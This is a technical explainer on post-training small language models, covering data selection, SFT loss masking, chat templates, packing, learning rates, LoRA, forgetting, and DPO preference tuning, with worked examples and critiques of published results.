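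H-MSAE, the method of Cui and colleagues, is designed to cover as many features as possible. At each step, it adds the example that contributes most among a small random sample of candidates. A feature's value grows with the total strength of the selected examples that have it, raised to the power 0.85. If ten equally strong examples share a feature, the second adds 80% as much as the first and the tenth adds 61%, so selection gradually shifts towards features that are less well covered. Specific features pass part of their strength to broader ones. For example, an example about sorting a list in Python might also count towards programming in general. Highly rated examples count for more.

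The program also limits how many examples it takes from each range of lengths, because Deita's quality scorer favours short ones. Cui and colleagues tested random selection on Qwen3-4B, and it averaged 56.6 over three runs with the same length limits, compared with 55.5 in a single run without them. H-MSAE averaged 58.9, so perhaps a third of its lead over random selection without limits came from choosing longer examples, which takes no extra work. Selecting by quality rating within the same length limits reached 58.1, so using features added less than a point.

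### TuluTalk

Djuhera and colleagues used quality ratings to decide the contents of TuluTalk, a complete chat mixture built from Tülu 3 and SmolTalk. An earlier section describes how the contents of those two datasets differ. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rated each prompt from "very poor" to "excellent" and the responses in multi-turn conversations from 0 to 5. Single-turn responses had a continuous reward score.

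The recipe was first tested on about 100,000 examples from each dataset. The first version kept only examples with excellent prompts. Multi-turn conversations also needed a response score of 5, and single-turn responses needed a reward above the median. This left about 80,000 examples. The strict filter also changed the mix of tasks. Requests for information made up 25% of Tülu 3 and 20% of SmolTalk, but only 12% of the subset. Advice, creative writing and reasoning shrank too, and much of the data that teaches a model to follow instructions belongs to these categories.

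The second version restored some of what was missing. For the categories that had shrunk, Djuhera and colleagues also accepted prompts rated merely "good", provided that the response scored well for its type. This added about 3,000 examples. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| | Tülu 3, 100,000 | SmolTalk, 100,000 | Quality only, 80,000 | Categories restored, 83,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 tests | 48.07 | 48.88 | 48.33 | 48.55 |
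| HumanEval (code) | 50.61 | 52.44 | 48.76 | 51.22 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 65.88 | 67.70 | 66.64 | 69.45 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 66.03 | 65.66 | 64.38 | 63.94 |

Filtering by quality alone gave the lowest code score of the four, and the 3,000 extra examples recovered about two thirds of the gap to SmolTalk. Those examples were added to help with following precise instructions, but this model's IFEval score fell slightly further, while SmolLM2-1.7B's rose from 49.19 to 52.50. Unfiltered SmolTalk kept the highest average on both models, so at this scale nothing in the trial favoured filtering over using the better of the two datasets. The differences are also small; on HumanEval, 2.46 points is four problems out of 164.

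Djuhera and colleagues then applied the second recipe to both datasets in full. The result has 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tülu 3 and 23% fewer than SmolTalk. This time it had the highest average on all five base models:

| Base model | Tülu 3 | SmolTalk | TuluTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.45 | 31.92 | 32.68 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 35.16 | 35.49 | 35.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.67 | 47.61 | 48.94 |
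| SmolLM3-3B | 47.68 | 47.85 | 48.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.32 | 51.38 | 51.62 |

In the detailed results, the row for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, repeats the row for MuSR, a reasoning test. In the trial, SmolLM2's HellaSwag row also repeats its GSM8K row. These must be copying errors, but they don't affect the averages. Working backward from the average gives a GPQA score of about 29 for TuluTalk on Llama-3.1-8B, not the printed 40.62.

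TuluTalk consistently leads the second-best dataset by 0.2 to 0.5 points, but the quality ratings may not be the reason. It draws on two datasets with complementary strengths, while each of its rivals draws on only one. Djuhera and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is training on 808,000 random examples from the two datasets combined. Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.49 on HumanEval with TuluTalk, about midway between its scores with SmolTalk and Tülu 3, as one would expect from a plain blend.

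The labelling also took a lot of computation. By the rule of thumb above, a 70-billion-parameter judge uses about as much computation to read an example once as a 1.7-billion-parameter model uses to train on it 14 times. That wouldn't be worthwhile just to shorten one small model's training by 14%. But the labels are public, so other developers can now filter both datasets without repeating the labelling. They can also train on the missing random subset to measure how much the ratings helped.

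## Supervised fine-tuning: loss, chat template and settings

Once a developer has chosen the examples, SFT works much like pretraining, except that only some of the tokens count toward the loss and the weights change much less.

### The loss on a short exchange

The SFT loss is the average negative log-probability of the response tokens:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

N is the number of unmasked tokens. Each p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, given the prompt and the earlier part of the response. That earlier part always contains the correct tokens, even where the model would have written something else. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69.

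In an invented exchange, the user asks "Is 7 prime?" and the response is "Yes, it is." The chat template puts a header before each message (an opening marker, the name of the role and a line break) and a closing marker after it. The table goes through the resulting string in order, with a mask of 1 for the tokens that count:

| Part of the string | Mask | Probability of each token | Loss of each token |
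|---|---|---|---|
| Header of the user's turn | 0 | – | – |
| "Is", "7", "prime", "?" | 0 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.05, 0.90 | 3.91, 4.61, 3.00, 0.11 |
| Closing marker | 0 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Header of the assistant's turn | 0 | – | – |
| "Yes", ",", "it", "is", "." | 1 | 0.50, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 | 0.69, 0.22, 0.11, 0.05, 0.22 |
| Closing marker | 1 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The losses on the six tokens that count add up to 2.68, so the average loss is 2.68/6 = 0.45. Half of it comes from the closing marker, because this model doesn't yet assign a high probability to the response ending there. Training on many such examples raises that probability.

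Without the mask, the user's five tokens would add 11.7 to the total loss, raising the mean loss to 14.4/11 = 1.31. About four fifths of the total would then come from predicting the user's message.

The assistant's header has a mask of 0 here because the program supplies it at inference. Hugging Face's sample template counts the header toward the loss. This does little harm, since the header never varies and the model soon predicts it with probability close to 1. But including the header's three tokens, which add almost no loss, would lower the average in the example from 0.45 to 0.30, so loss values from two training programs are comparable only if both use the same mask.

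Developers also average the loss in different ways. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala et al., 2025) divides the summed loss by the total number of response tokens across all examples, as in the formula above. *LIONs* (Yu, Wu et al., 2024) writes the loss as an average within each response. If one response has 10 tokens and another has 990, the first method gives the long response 99% of the weight, while the second gives each response half.

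The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two common loss masks for conversations with several turns. One includes only the last response in the loss, and the other includes every assistant response. With the first mask, a developer can still train on the earlier responses by splitting a conversation with five responses into five examples, each ending at a different response.

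### When the templates don't match

Every model family has its own chat template. ChatML, the simplest of the popular ones, does little more than mark each turn and name the role. Gemma 3's template puts the system message into the first user turn, and Llama 3's template supports built-in tools such as a Python interpreter.

Hugging Face wrote a new chat template for SmolLM3 because Qwen3's template drops the reasoning from every turn except the last. This saves space when a user is chatting with the model, but Hugging Face considered it important to keep the reasoning in all turns during training, probably because the loss covers every assistant turn. If the template removed the earlier reasoning, the model would train on many responses that skip reasoning even though it is turned on. When reasoning is off, SmolLM3's template inserts an empty reasoning block at the start of the response.

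The chat template used in deployment has to match the one used in training, because the model was trained to respond to particular tokens. If the model was trained to end its responses with one marker and the program running it stops only at a different one, generation continues past the end of the response, and the model can go on to write the user's next question. If the assistant's header is missing, the model may continue the user's message. A missing line break is harder to notice because the model still responds, though its prompt is formatted slightly differently from those in training.

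Few studies have measured the effect of a template mismatch. *CrisisSense-LLM* (2024) fine-tuned Llama models to classify social media posts about disasters, and accuracy fell significantly when the prompt template was changed after training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) fine-tuned existing chat models on plain sentences with no template, which strongly degraded their ability to follow instructions. Wrapping every sentence as a user message avoided the problem. Neither experiment used an ordinary chat mixture, so the size of the damage to models trained on one is unknown.

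Developers can check for a mismatch by rendering the same conversation with the training code and with the deployment code, then comparing the two lists of tokens. This comparison wouldn't have caught SmolLM3's missing system messages, because the template worked but the data fed into it was wrong. Reading a few fully rendered training examples would have revealed that problem.

### Masking the user's turns

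When Hugging Face masked the user's turns in SmolLM3's trial mixture, most scores rose by no more than a few points, with IFEval gaining the most. The developers think a model trained with the mask is less likely to restate the prompt and follows its constraints more closely.

The benefit of masking seems to depend on the amount of data. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the Gemma-2B base model with packing and averaged its scores on a standard set of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge tests. Masking raised the average from 47.95 to 48.34 with 10,000 examples, and from 47.14 to 53.80 with 1.6 million.

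*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that training on the prompts as well as the responses can help on datasets with few examples and on those with long prompts and short responses, and attributed this to less overfitting. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports a similar result for Llama 3.1 8B trained on 30,000 synthetic examples. The model averaged 39.4 when trained on the prompts and 38.7 when they were masked. With English and French left out, the gap was wider, 31.8 to 29.7, probably because the prompts are useful training text in languages the model barely knows.

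Chatterjee and colleagues went further and argued that full masking is rarely the best choice. They gave prompt tokens and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.2, and trained 525 models using five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. Full masking means a prompt weight of 0 and a response weight of 1. It did not have the highest average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the best weights beat it by 6.55% on average.

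This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers picked the best of 35 settings for each combination using the same tests on which they reported the gain. If only noise separated the settings, ordinary masking would still come first in none of the 15 combinations about 65% of the time. The gain was below 5% in nine combinations. In the other six it was between 10% and 20%, which is hard to attribute to noise.

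For IFEval, the best prompt weight averaged 0.48, close to the average of about 0.51 expected from picking settings at random from the grid. The figure seems to contradict SmolLM3's result, but it may mean only that the weight made little difference to that test. For BBH, the set of hard reasoning tasks, the best weight averaged 0.17, clearly below the chance average. Masking the user's turns is still the sensible default for a large chat mixture, but when the dataset is small, it is worth doing one extra run without masking them.

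### Packing and the number of updates

Hugging Face packed the examples using best-fit decreasing, which sorts them from longest to shortest and puts each into the fullest sequence that still has room for it.

If the limit is 4,000 tokens, four examples of 3,000, 2,500, 1,500 and 1,000 tokens fit exactly into two sequences. The first two examples each start a sequence, the third fits beside the 2,500, and the fourth fits beside the 3,000. Padding all four to the length of the longest would take 12,000 positions, a third of them empty, instead of 8,000.

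On the trial mixture, packing made Hugging Face's training three to five times faster, depending on the batch size. It also put up to 33 times as many tokens into each update. The mixture has 96,555 examples, so one epoch at a batch size of 128 takes about 750 updates without packing. With 33 times as many tokens in each update, the model would see the same text in only about 23. IFEval scores fell significantly at this batch size, and the average over all tests fell once the batch size went above 32.

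Yu and colleagues got the opposite result on an even smaller dataset. With 10,000 examples from Deita and a batch size of 32, packing without loss masking averaged 47.95, while padding averaged 42.49. They suspect that padding makes a model overfit to the chat template, because every sequence then starts with the same tokens.

Their token counts suggest another explanation. Examples in that dataset average about 8,000 tokens, and the runs with padding cut every example off at 2,048. If the runs with packing instead split long examples across several sequences, they trained on far more text and made nearly four times as many updates. Packing reduced the number of updates for SmolLM3 and probably increased it for Gemma, and in both cases the model with more updates did better.

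*Packing Analysis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared packing and padding on models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and datasets of 69,000 to 1.2 million examples, and concluded that packing is more appropriate for large models or large datasets. This fits Hugging Face's advice to start with packing and consider turning it off for small, varied datasets. Reducing the batch size is worth trying first, since it restores some of the updates lost to packing and keeps most of the speed.

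### Learning rate, batch size and epochs

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. Hugging Face pretrained SmolLM3 with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. For SFT on the trial mixture, it got the best average scores with 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁵, 20 to 70 times smaller. Higher rates lowered the average by only a few points but sharply reduced the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition.

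Other studies of small models arrived at quite different settings:

| Study | Models | Best rate for full fine-tuning | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 in the first runs | 5 better than 1 |
| Pareja and colleagues | Granite 7B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,840 or 7,680 better than 128 | up to 10 |
| Pareja and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | large | up to 10 |
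| O'Neill and colleagues | Qwen3 and Llama 3, 0.6B to 32B | about 3 × 10⁻⁵ | smaller gives lower loss | about 2 |

In *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*, Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024) trained models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on mixtures of instructions, knowledge and skills. With Granite 7B, raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.76 to 6.47 and the share of GSM8K problems solved from 38% to 30%. The lowest rate in that comparison gave the best scores, so the optimum may be lower still.

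The results differ most from common practice on batch size. Increasing it from 128 to 7,680 raised Granite's MT-Bench score from 6.41 to 6.83 and its MMLU score from 51.6% to 52.9%. But the large batches needed about 4.8 times as many examples, counting repeats, to reach their best MT-Bench score, and each configuration had only one run. A developer with a fixed budget may have to stop training before the large batch outperforms the small one.

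O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), at the company Baseten, measured the opposite trend in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained nine models on 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks. In a single epoch, smaller batches reached a lower validation loss (the loss on examples held back from training) because they allowed more updates. The two findings are compatible because small batches make more progress in a short run, while large ones can give better results if training continues long enough.

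The two groups also disagree about learning-rate schedules. Pareja and colleagues found that warmup made no difference and that a constant rate did about as well as a decaying one. O'Neill and colleagues found that decay beat a constant rate in all six comparisons at the best LoRA rate, and that constant-rate runs became unstable at three times that rate. A constant rate helped only when the rate was too low. Decay seems to matter when the rate is close to the highest at which the model trains stably, so it is the safer choice for anyone who hasn't tested several rates.

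Training SmolLM3 on the trial mixture for five epochs instead of one raised its average score by a few points and nearly doubled its coding score on LiveCodeBench with reasoning on.

O'Neill and colleagues recommend stopping at about two epochs. Validation loss reached its lowest point by then in every model they tested, and afterwards rose by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. The rising loss alone was a poor reason to stop, because an LLM judge's scores on the customer's task held steady or improved up to eight epochs. But when they fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a customer-support task, its score on IFEval, which measures instruction following, fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight.

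The models' different starting points probably explain much of this disagreement. The 8-billion-parameter models in the Baseten study scored 0.78 on IFEval before any fine-tuning, so they already followed instructions well and could lose some of that ability. SmolLM3 started from a base model, and its mixture included plenty of instruction following and chat. Five passes over such a mixture improve the same general skills that eight passes over one customer's tickets weaken.

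New examples, when available, are better than repeated ones. When O'Neill and colleagues replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with 10,000 different examples, keeping the total amount of training the same, validation loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

None of these settings transfers reliably between models. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained more than 1,000 SFT models and found that some effects of the training data held for every base model while others varied substantially. The best learning rate evidently varies between models too, since those in the table differ by a factor of thirty. For a new base model, it makes sense to test four or five rates between 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ on a small part of the mixture before comparing datasets. Otherwise, a dataset can look bad because the rate didn't suit it.

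### Starting from a mid-trained model

The largest improvement in SmolLM3's SFT experiments came from changing the starting model. Hugging Face took the idea from Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces in two stages. The first stage raised its AIME 2024 score from 10.0 to 30.0, and fine-tuning then raised it to 43.3.

SmolLM3's developers compared training on OpenThoughts, on a separate set of traces published by NVIDIA, and on both together. They used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and plain ChatML, to avoid tying the model to SmolLM3's own template too early. The combination worked best, followed by NVIDIA's traces and then OpenThoughts.

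They then ran SFT on the same trial mixture, but started from one of these mid-trained checkpoints. With reasoning on, scores on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench nearly tripled, and the score on GPQA Diamond's science questions rose by 10 points. The gains with reasoning off were smaller.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of a separate mid-training stage. Mid-training for the released model covered about 140 billion tokens, roughly 1,800 times as many as the trial mixture, so the mid-trained model was trained on far more reasoning data. A run that put the same traces into the SFT set would show whether the order matters. It would take about as much compute as the mid-training did, which may be why Hugging Face didn't report one.

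Hugging Face advises against mid-training when the base model already has the skill. It also advises against it for shallow goals, such as a writing style or casual conversation, and suggests spending the compute on preference tuning or reinforcement learning instead. Running SFT first shows which skills stay weak and may need mid-training. Many base models from 2026 have already trained on large numbers of reasoning traces, so adding more will probably help less than it did for SmolLM3. Mid-training can also do damage, as it did to SmolLM3's handling of long texts.

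### LoRA: memory and computation

All the SmolLM3 experiments above used full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. LoRA adds the product of two thin trained matrices, B and A, to each fixed weight matrix W:

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

The rank r is the smaller dimension of A and B, and α scales their effect. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 64, A and B together have 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 weights, or 3.1% as many. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged at the start of training.

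LoRA saves memory mainly because a trained weight needs much more memory than a fixed one. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight it updates, normally as 32-bit numbers. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) identifies these optimizer states as the main source of the saving. In a common setup, each trained weight takes about 16 bytes (2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the two averages), compared with 2 bytes for a fixed weight.

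For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning therefore needs about 27 GB. In the Baseten study, LoRA at rank 64 trained 8.6% as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B has. This requires 3.4 GB for the frozen weights and 2.3 GB for A and B, including their gradients and optimizer state. Both methods need additional memory to process the text, and this can exceed the rest when reasoning traces are long. Still, LoRA makes training possible on an ordinary graphics card.

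The saving in computation is less certain. For every weight matrix, full fine-tuning performs three multiplications of similar size: one to run the model forward, one to pass the error backward and one to work out how W should change. LoRA replaces the last with two much smaller calculations. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) derives from this that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. But when O'Neill and colleagues timed both methods on eight GPUs, each update took almost the same time. Their software used only a small part of the GPUs' capacity, so doing less arithmetic saved little time.

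### LoRA: how much it learns

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, testing several learning rates for each. At high ranks, LoRA's loss curve nearly matched that of full fine-tuning. At low ranks, the loss followed the same curve at first but then decreased more slowly, possibly because the small matrices had reached their capacity.

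A rough calculation shows when a dataset might exceed LoRA's capacity. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that memorizing a typical dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-64 LoRA on a 3-billion-parameter model trains roughly 200 million parameters, enough to store about 400 million bits. SmolLM3's trial mixture of 76 million tokens fits easily. Its final mixture of 1.8 billion tokens may not, although learning a general skill takes less capacity than memorizing every word. LoRA looks unsuitable for a run like MiniCPM5-2B's, with 400 billion tokens of SFT data.

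The Baseten results are similar. Full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA on validation loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of the improvement. The gain from raising the LoRA rank levelled off at a rank of about 64.

LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and poorly chosen rates have made it look worse than it is. Thinking Machines Lab found the best rate to be about ten times that of full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33, with 1 × 10⁻³ working well for every model they tested, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their runs were short, and Thinking Machines Lab saw signs that shorter runs need a higher ratio, because LoRA's B matrix starts at zero and takes time to grow.

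*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how much a poorly chosen learning rate can lower scores. In 15 runs of each method on a task of classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. The researchers had fixed both learning rates in advance, and both turned out to be four times too high. This lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so the choice of rate could account for the whole gap. Poorly chosen rates may also explain the gains reported for many improved versions of LoRA. According to *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), plain LoRA and its variants perform about equally well once each has a suitable rate, including on Gemma-3-1B.

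LoRA works better when it covers all the layers. Early users often applied it only to the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this learned less, even with the same number of trained parameters. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank doesn't help. Pareja and colleagues recommend very large batches but didn't test LoRA, so following their recommendation with LoRA is risky.

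### Forgetting

SFT can damage skills the model already had. In the Baseten study, training on one customer's task lowered scores on the other three by 0.05 to 0.44. It also lowered scores on IFEval, which tests general instruction following.

LoRA's reputation for preventing forgetting goes back to the 2024 paper *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Some later experiments support it. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports training BERT, an older model that classifies text, on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, 59.5% against 64.5%, so it protected the old tasks partly by learning less.

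Other experiments found no protection. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports similar forgetting with the two methods, and in the Baseten study IFEval scores fell about equally with both.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) offers the best explanation for the conflict. Earlier studies usually compared the methods at the learning rate where each learned most. Liu and colleagues instead trained GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B at many rates, saved checkpoints, and plotted how much each checkpoint had learned against how much it had forgotten. For every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2, they found a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Full fine-tuning showed the same advantage when they trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. When they looked only at the best learning rate for each method, they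 reproduced the 2024 result.

Their approximation for forgetting shows why a lower rate helps. At the end of pretraining, the model sits near a low point of the pretraining loss, where small changes to the weights do little damage. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by about

½ × ΔᵀHΔ

where H describes how steeply that loss curves in each direction. Halving the change cuts the damage to a quarter. The progress on the new task, at least at first, only falls by about half. Full fine-tuning at a modest rate can therefore keep most of what it learns at a much smaller cost.

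The formula also suggests that the direction of the change matters, and that direction depends partly on the optimizer. Liu and colleagues found the best balance when fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining, whether that was AdamW, the standard variant of Adam, or the newer Muon. O'Neill and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with each optimizer, and Muon kept IFEval 0.09 higher on average with about the same task score. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding if Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 with AdamW, which most developers used at the time, because AdamW should then have given the better balance. The question is still open, since O'Neill and colleagues tested only one checkpoint per optimizer and task.

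*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, even when their scores are equal. For a developer of a small chat model, the best reason to choose LoRA is that it needs less memory. A lower learning rate and fewer passes over narrow data are the better-supported ways to limit forgetting. Letting the learning rate decay may also help. In the one case that O'Neill and colleagues tested, Qwen3-8B scored 0.39 on IFEval after eight epochs with decay, compared with 0.15 at a constant rate.

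## Preference tuning: pairs, losses and settings

Adding SFT data eventually stops helping. Hugging Face gives the example of a model that still can't repair its own faulty code, because SFT only trains it to reproduce the responses in the data. Preference tuning instead trains the model on comparisons between two responses. Because the model already follows instructions, preference tuning needs much less data than SFT, but the results depend heavily on how the developer makes the pairs.

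### Three ways to make pairs

The judge-ranked method compares responses from several models. UltraFeedback, the dataset behind Zephyr, uses GPT-4's ratings in this way. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) describes how Ai2 did the same on a larger scale for Tülu 3. Ai2 collected responses from models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct to 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored the responses, and Ai2 paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. The scoring alone cost about $10,000.

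A developer can skip the judge by assuming that the stronger model wrote the better response. Intel made pairs from an existing dataset by choosing GPT-4's responses over GPT-3.5's. Hugging Face did the same for SmolLM3, choosing Qwen3-32B's responses over Qwen3-0.6B's. It generated more than 250,000 pairs from the prompts in Tülu 3's preference set because no preference data with reasoning traces existed at the time.

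On-policy pairs come from the model being trained. It generates several responses to each prompt, and a reward model or a checking program grades them. The rejected responses therefore contain mistakes that this model makes. Snorkel AI split UltraFeedback's prompts into three parts and used one part per round, with responses generated by the model from the previous round.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, compared these methods on the same 32,000 prompts. They also tried a fourth, in which GPT-4-turbo lightly revises the model's own response and the revision becomes the chosen response. The table gives the change in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero is a variant of DPO, explained below.

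| Chosen response | Rejected response | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's, preferred by a judge | Another model's | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| The model's own, preferred by a judge | The model's own | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo's revision | The model's original | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own response | The model's own | −5.00 | −1.70 |

These scores come from the best of 18 checkpoints, which inflates every row. On a second version of the test, training on any of the first three kinds of pair raised the score by 4 to 6 points, so their ranking is uncertain. But using GPT-4-turbo's own responses as the preferred ones lowered the score on both versions. Those responses differ from the model's in length, layout and wording as well as quality, and the model can learn any of these differences during training. A revision keeps most of the original response, so a larger share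 of the differences are improvements.

### The DPO loss on one pair

DPO uses two copies of the model. One is in training, and the other, the reference, stays fixed. The reference is normally the SFT model. For each response, a program computes

log-ratio = log (probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference)

and the loss on a pair, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

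loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting.

At the start, the two copies are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose training raises the log-ratio of the chosen response to 2, making it 7.4 times as probable as before, and lowers that of the rejected response to −1, making it about a third as probable. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is 0.574, the loss is 0.554.

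The margin also affects the size of the pair's gradient, which is proportional to β × σ(−margin). In the example, σ(−margin) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.43. If the model had moved the wrong way, to a margin of −0.3, the factor would be 0.57. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore count for more. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

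### What beta does

Rafailov and colleagues started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on human preferences, which is to maximize

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference's, so β is the price of moving. The model that strikes the best balance has

new probability = reference probability × e^(reward/β) ÷ Z

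where Z makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to 1. When you divide this equation for the chosen response by the same equation for the rejected one, Z cancels. The odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of e^(reward difference/β). If the rewards differ by 1, a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, while a β of 0.5 multiplies them by only 7.4. A larger β holds the model closer to the reference.

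Taking logarithms turns the same equation into

reward difference = β × (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected)

which is the margin in the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues assume that people prefer the chosen response with probability σ(reward difference), a standard model of choice known as Bradley–Terry. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. This is why DPO doesn't need a separate reward model.

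The same effect appears during training. With log-ratios of +2 and −1, σ(−margin) is 0.43 when β is 0.1 but 0.18 when β is 0.5. With a larger β, a smaller change in the model brings both this value and the pair's loss close to zero.

Lower values of β give the model more freedom to move away from the reference, but Hugging Face's playbook describes them as keeping it close and higher values as letting it match the preference data. In the playbook's experiment with values between 0.01 and 0.99, a β of 0.1 gave SmolLM3 the best scores with reasoning on and off, and lower values left it worse than the SFT checkpoint. Hugging Face concluded that matching the preferences matters more than staying near the reference. The result suggests the opposite, because the runs with the most freedom to move did worst. It makes sense to start at 0.1 and try higher values before lower ones.

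### Learning from the gap

SFT trains the model to copy the chosen response, so a response worse than the model's own makes the model worse. DPO trains on the difference between two responses, which can improve the model even when neither response is good. Geng and colleagues call this the delta learning hypothesis.

The clearest test measured bold headings, of which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses lowered it to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both responses left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. DPO on the original pairs had taught the model to write more headings without teaching it to stop at three.

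They then applied the idea to general skills. Starting from Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model, they replaced the judged pairs with pairs from two small models of the same family:

| Preference pairs | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's judged pairs | 63.0 |

Qwen2.5-3B averages 57.5, about the same as the model that learned from it. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, its labels matched the size rule 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave 62.9, no improvement over using the size rule.

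A larger quality gap between the two responses in a pair helps only up to a point. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, and results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 on a judge's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the student model worse, both of which preferred the 72-billion-parameter model's responses, in one case over the 32-billion model's and in the other over the 14-billion model's. During these runs, the student's probability fell for both responses in the pair. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are much better than the student's own, lowering their probabilities makes the student unlearn good behaviour.

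They also proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each model is an arrow, and its quality is the cosine of the angle between that arrow and the correct one. If the student's cosine is 0.8 and the two teachers' are 0.3 and 0.1, copying either teacher would harm the student. But the difference between the teachers' arrows, each scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in the correct direction. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, those errors are usually almost at right angles to the student's, so they add little to its mistakes.

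Language models may not satisfy that last condition. For instance, if the chosen responses are nearly always longer and the student already writes overly long responses, the error in the pairs is in the same direction as the student's own.

Ai2 used delta learning for Olmo 3's Think models after more SFT on Qwen3-32B's traces made them worse. It paired Qwen3-32B's traces with much weaker ones from Qwen3-0.6B for 200,000 prompts. DPO on these pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 57.6 to 62.7 on AIME 2025 and from 67.8 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench, but lowered its MATH and IFEval scores by 2 points each. Reinforcement learning also produced larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT.

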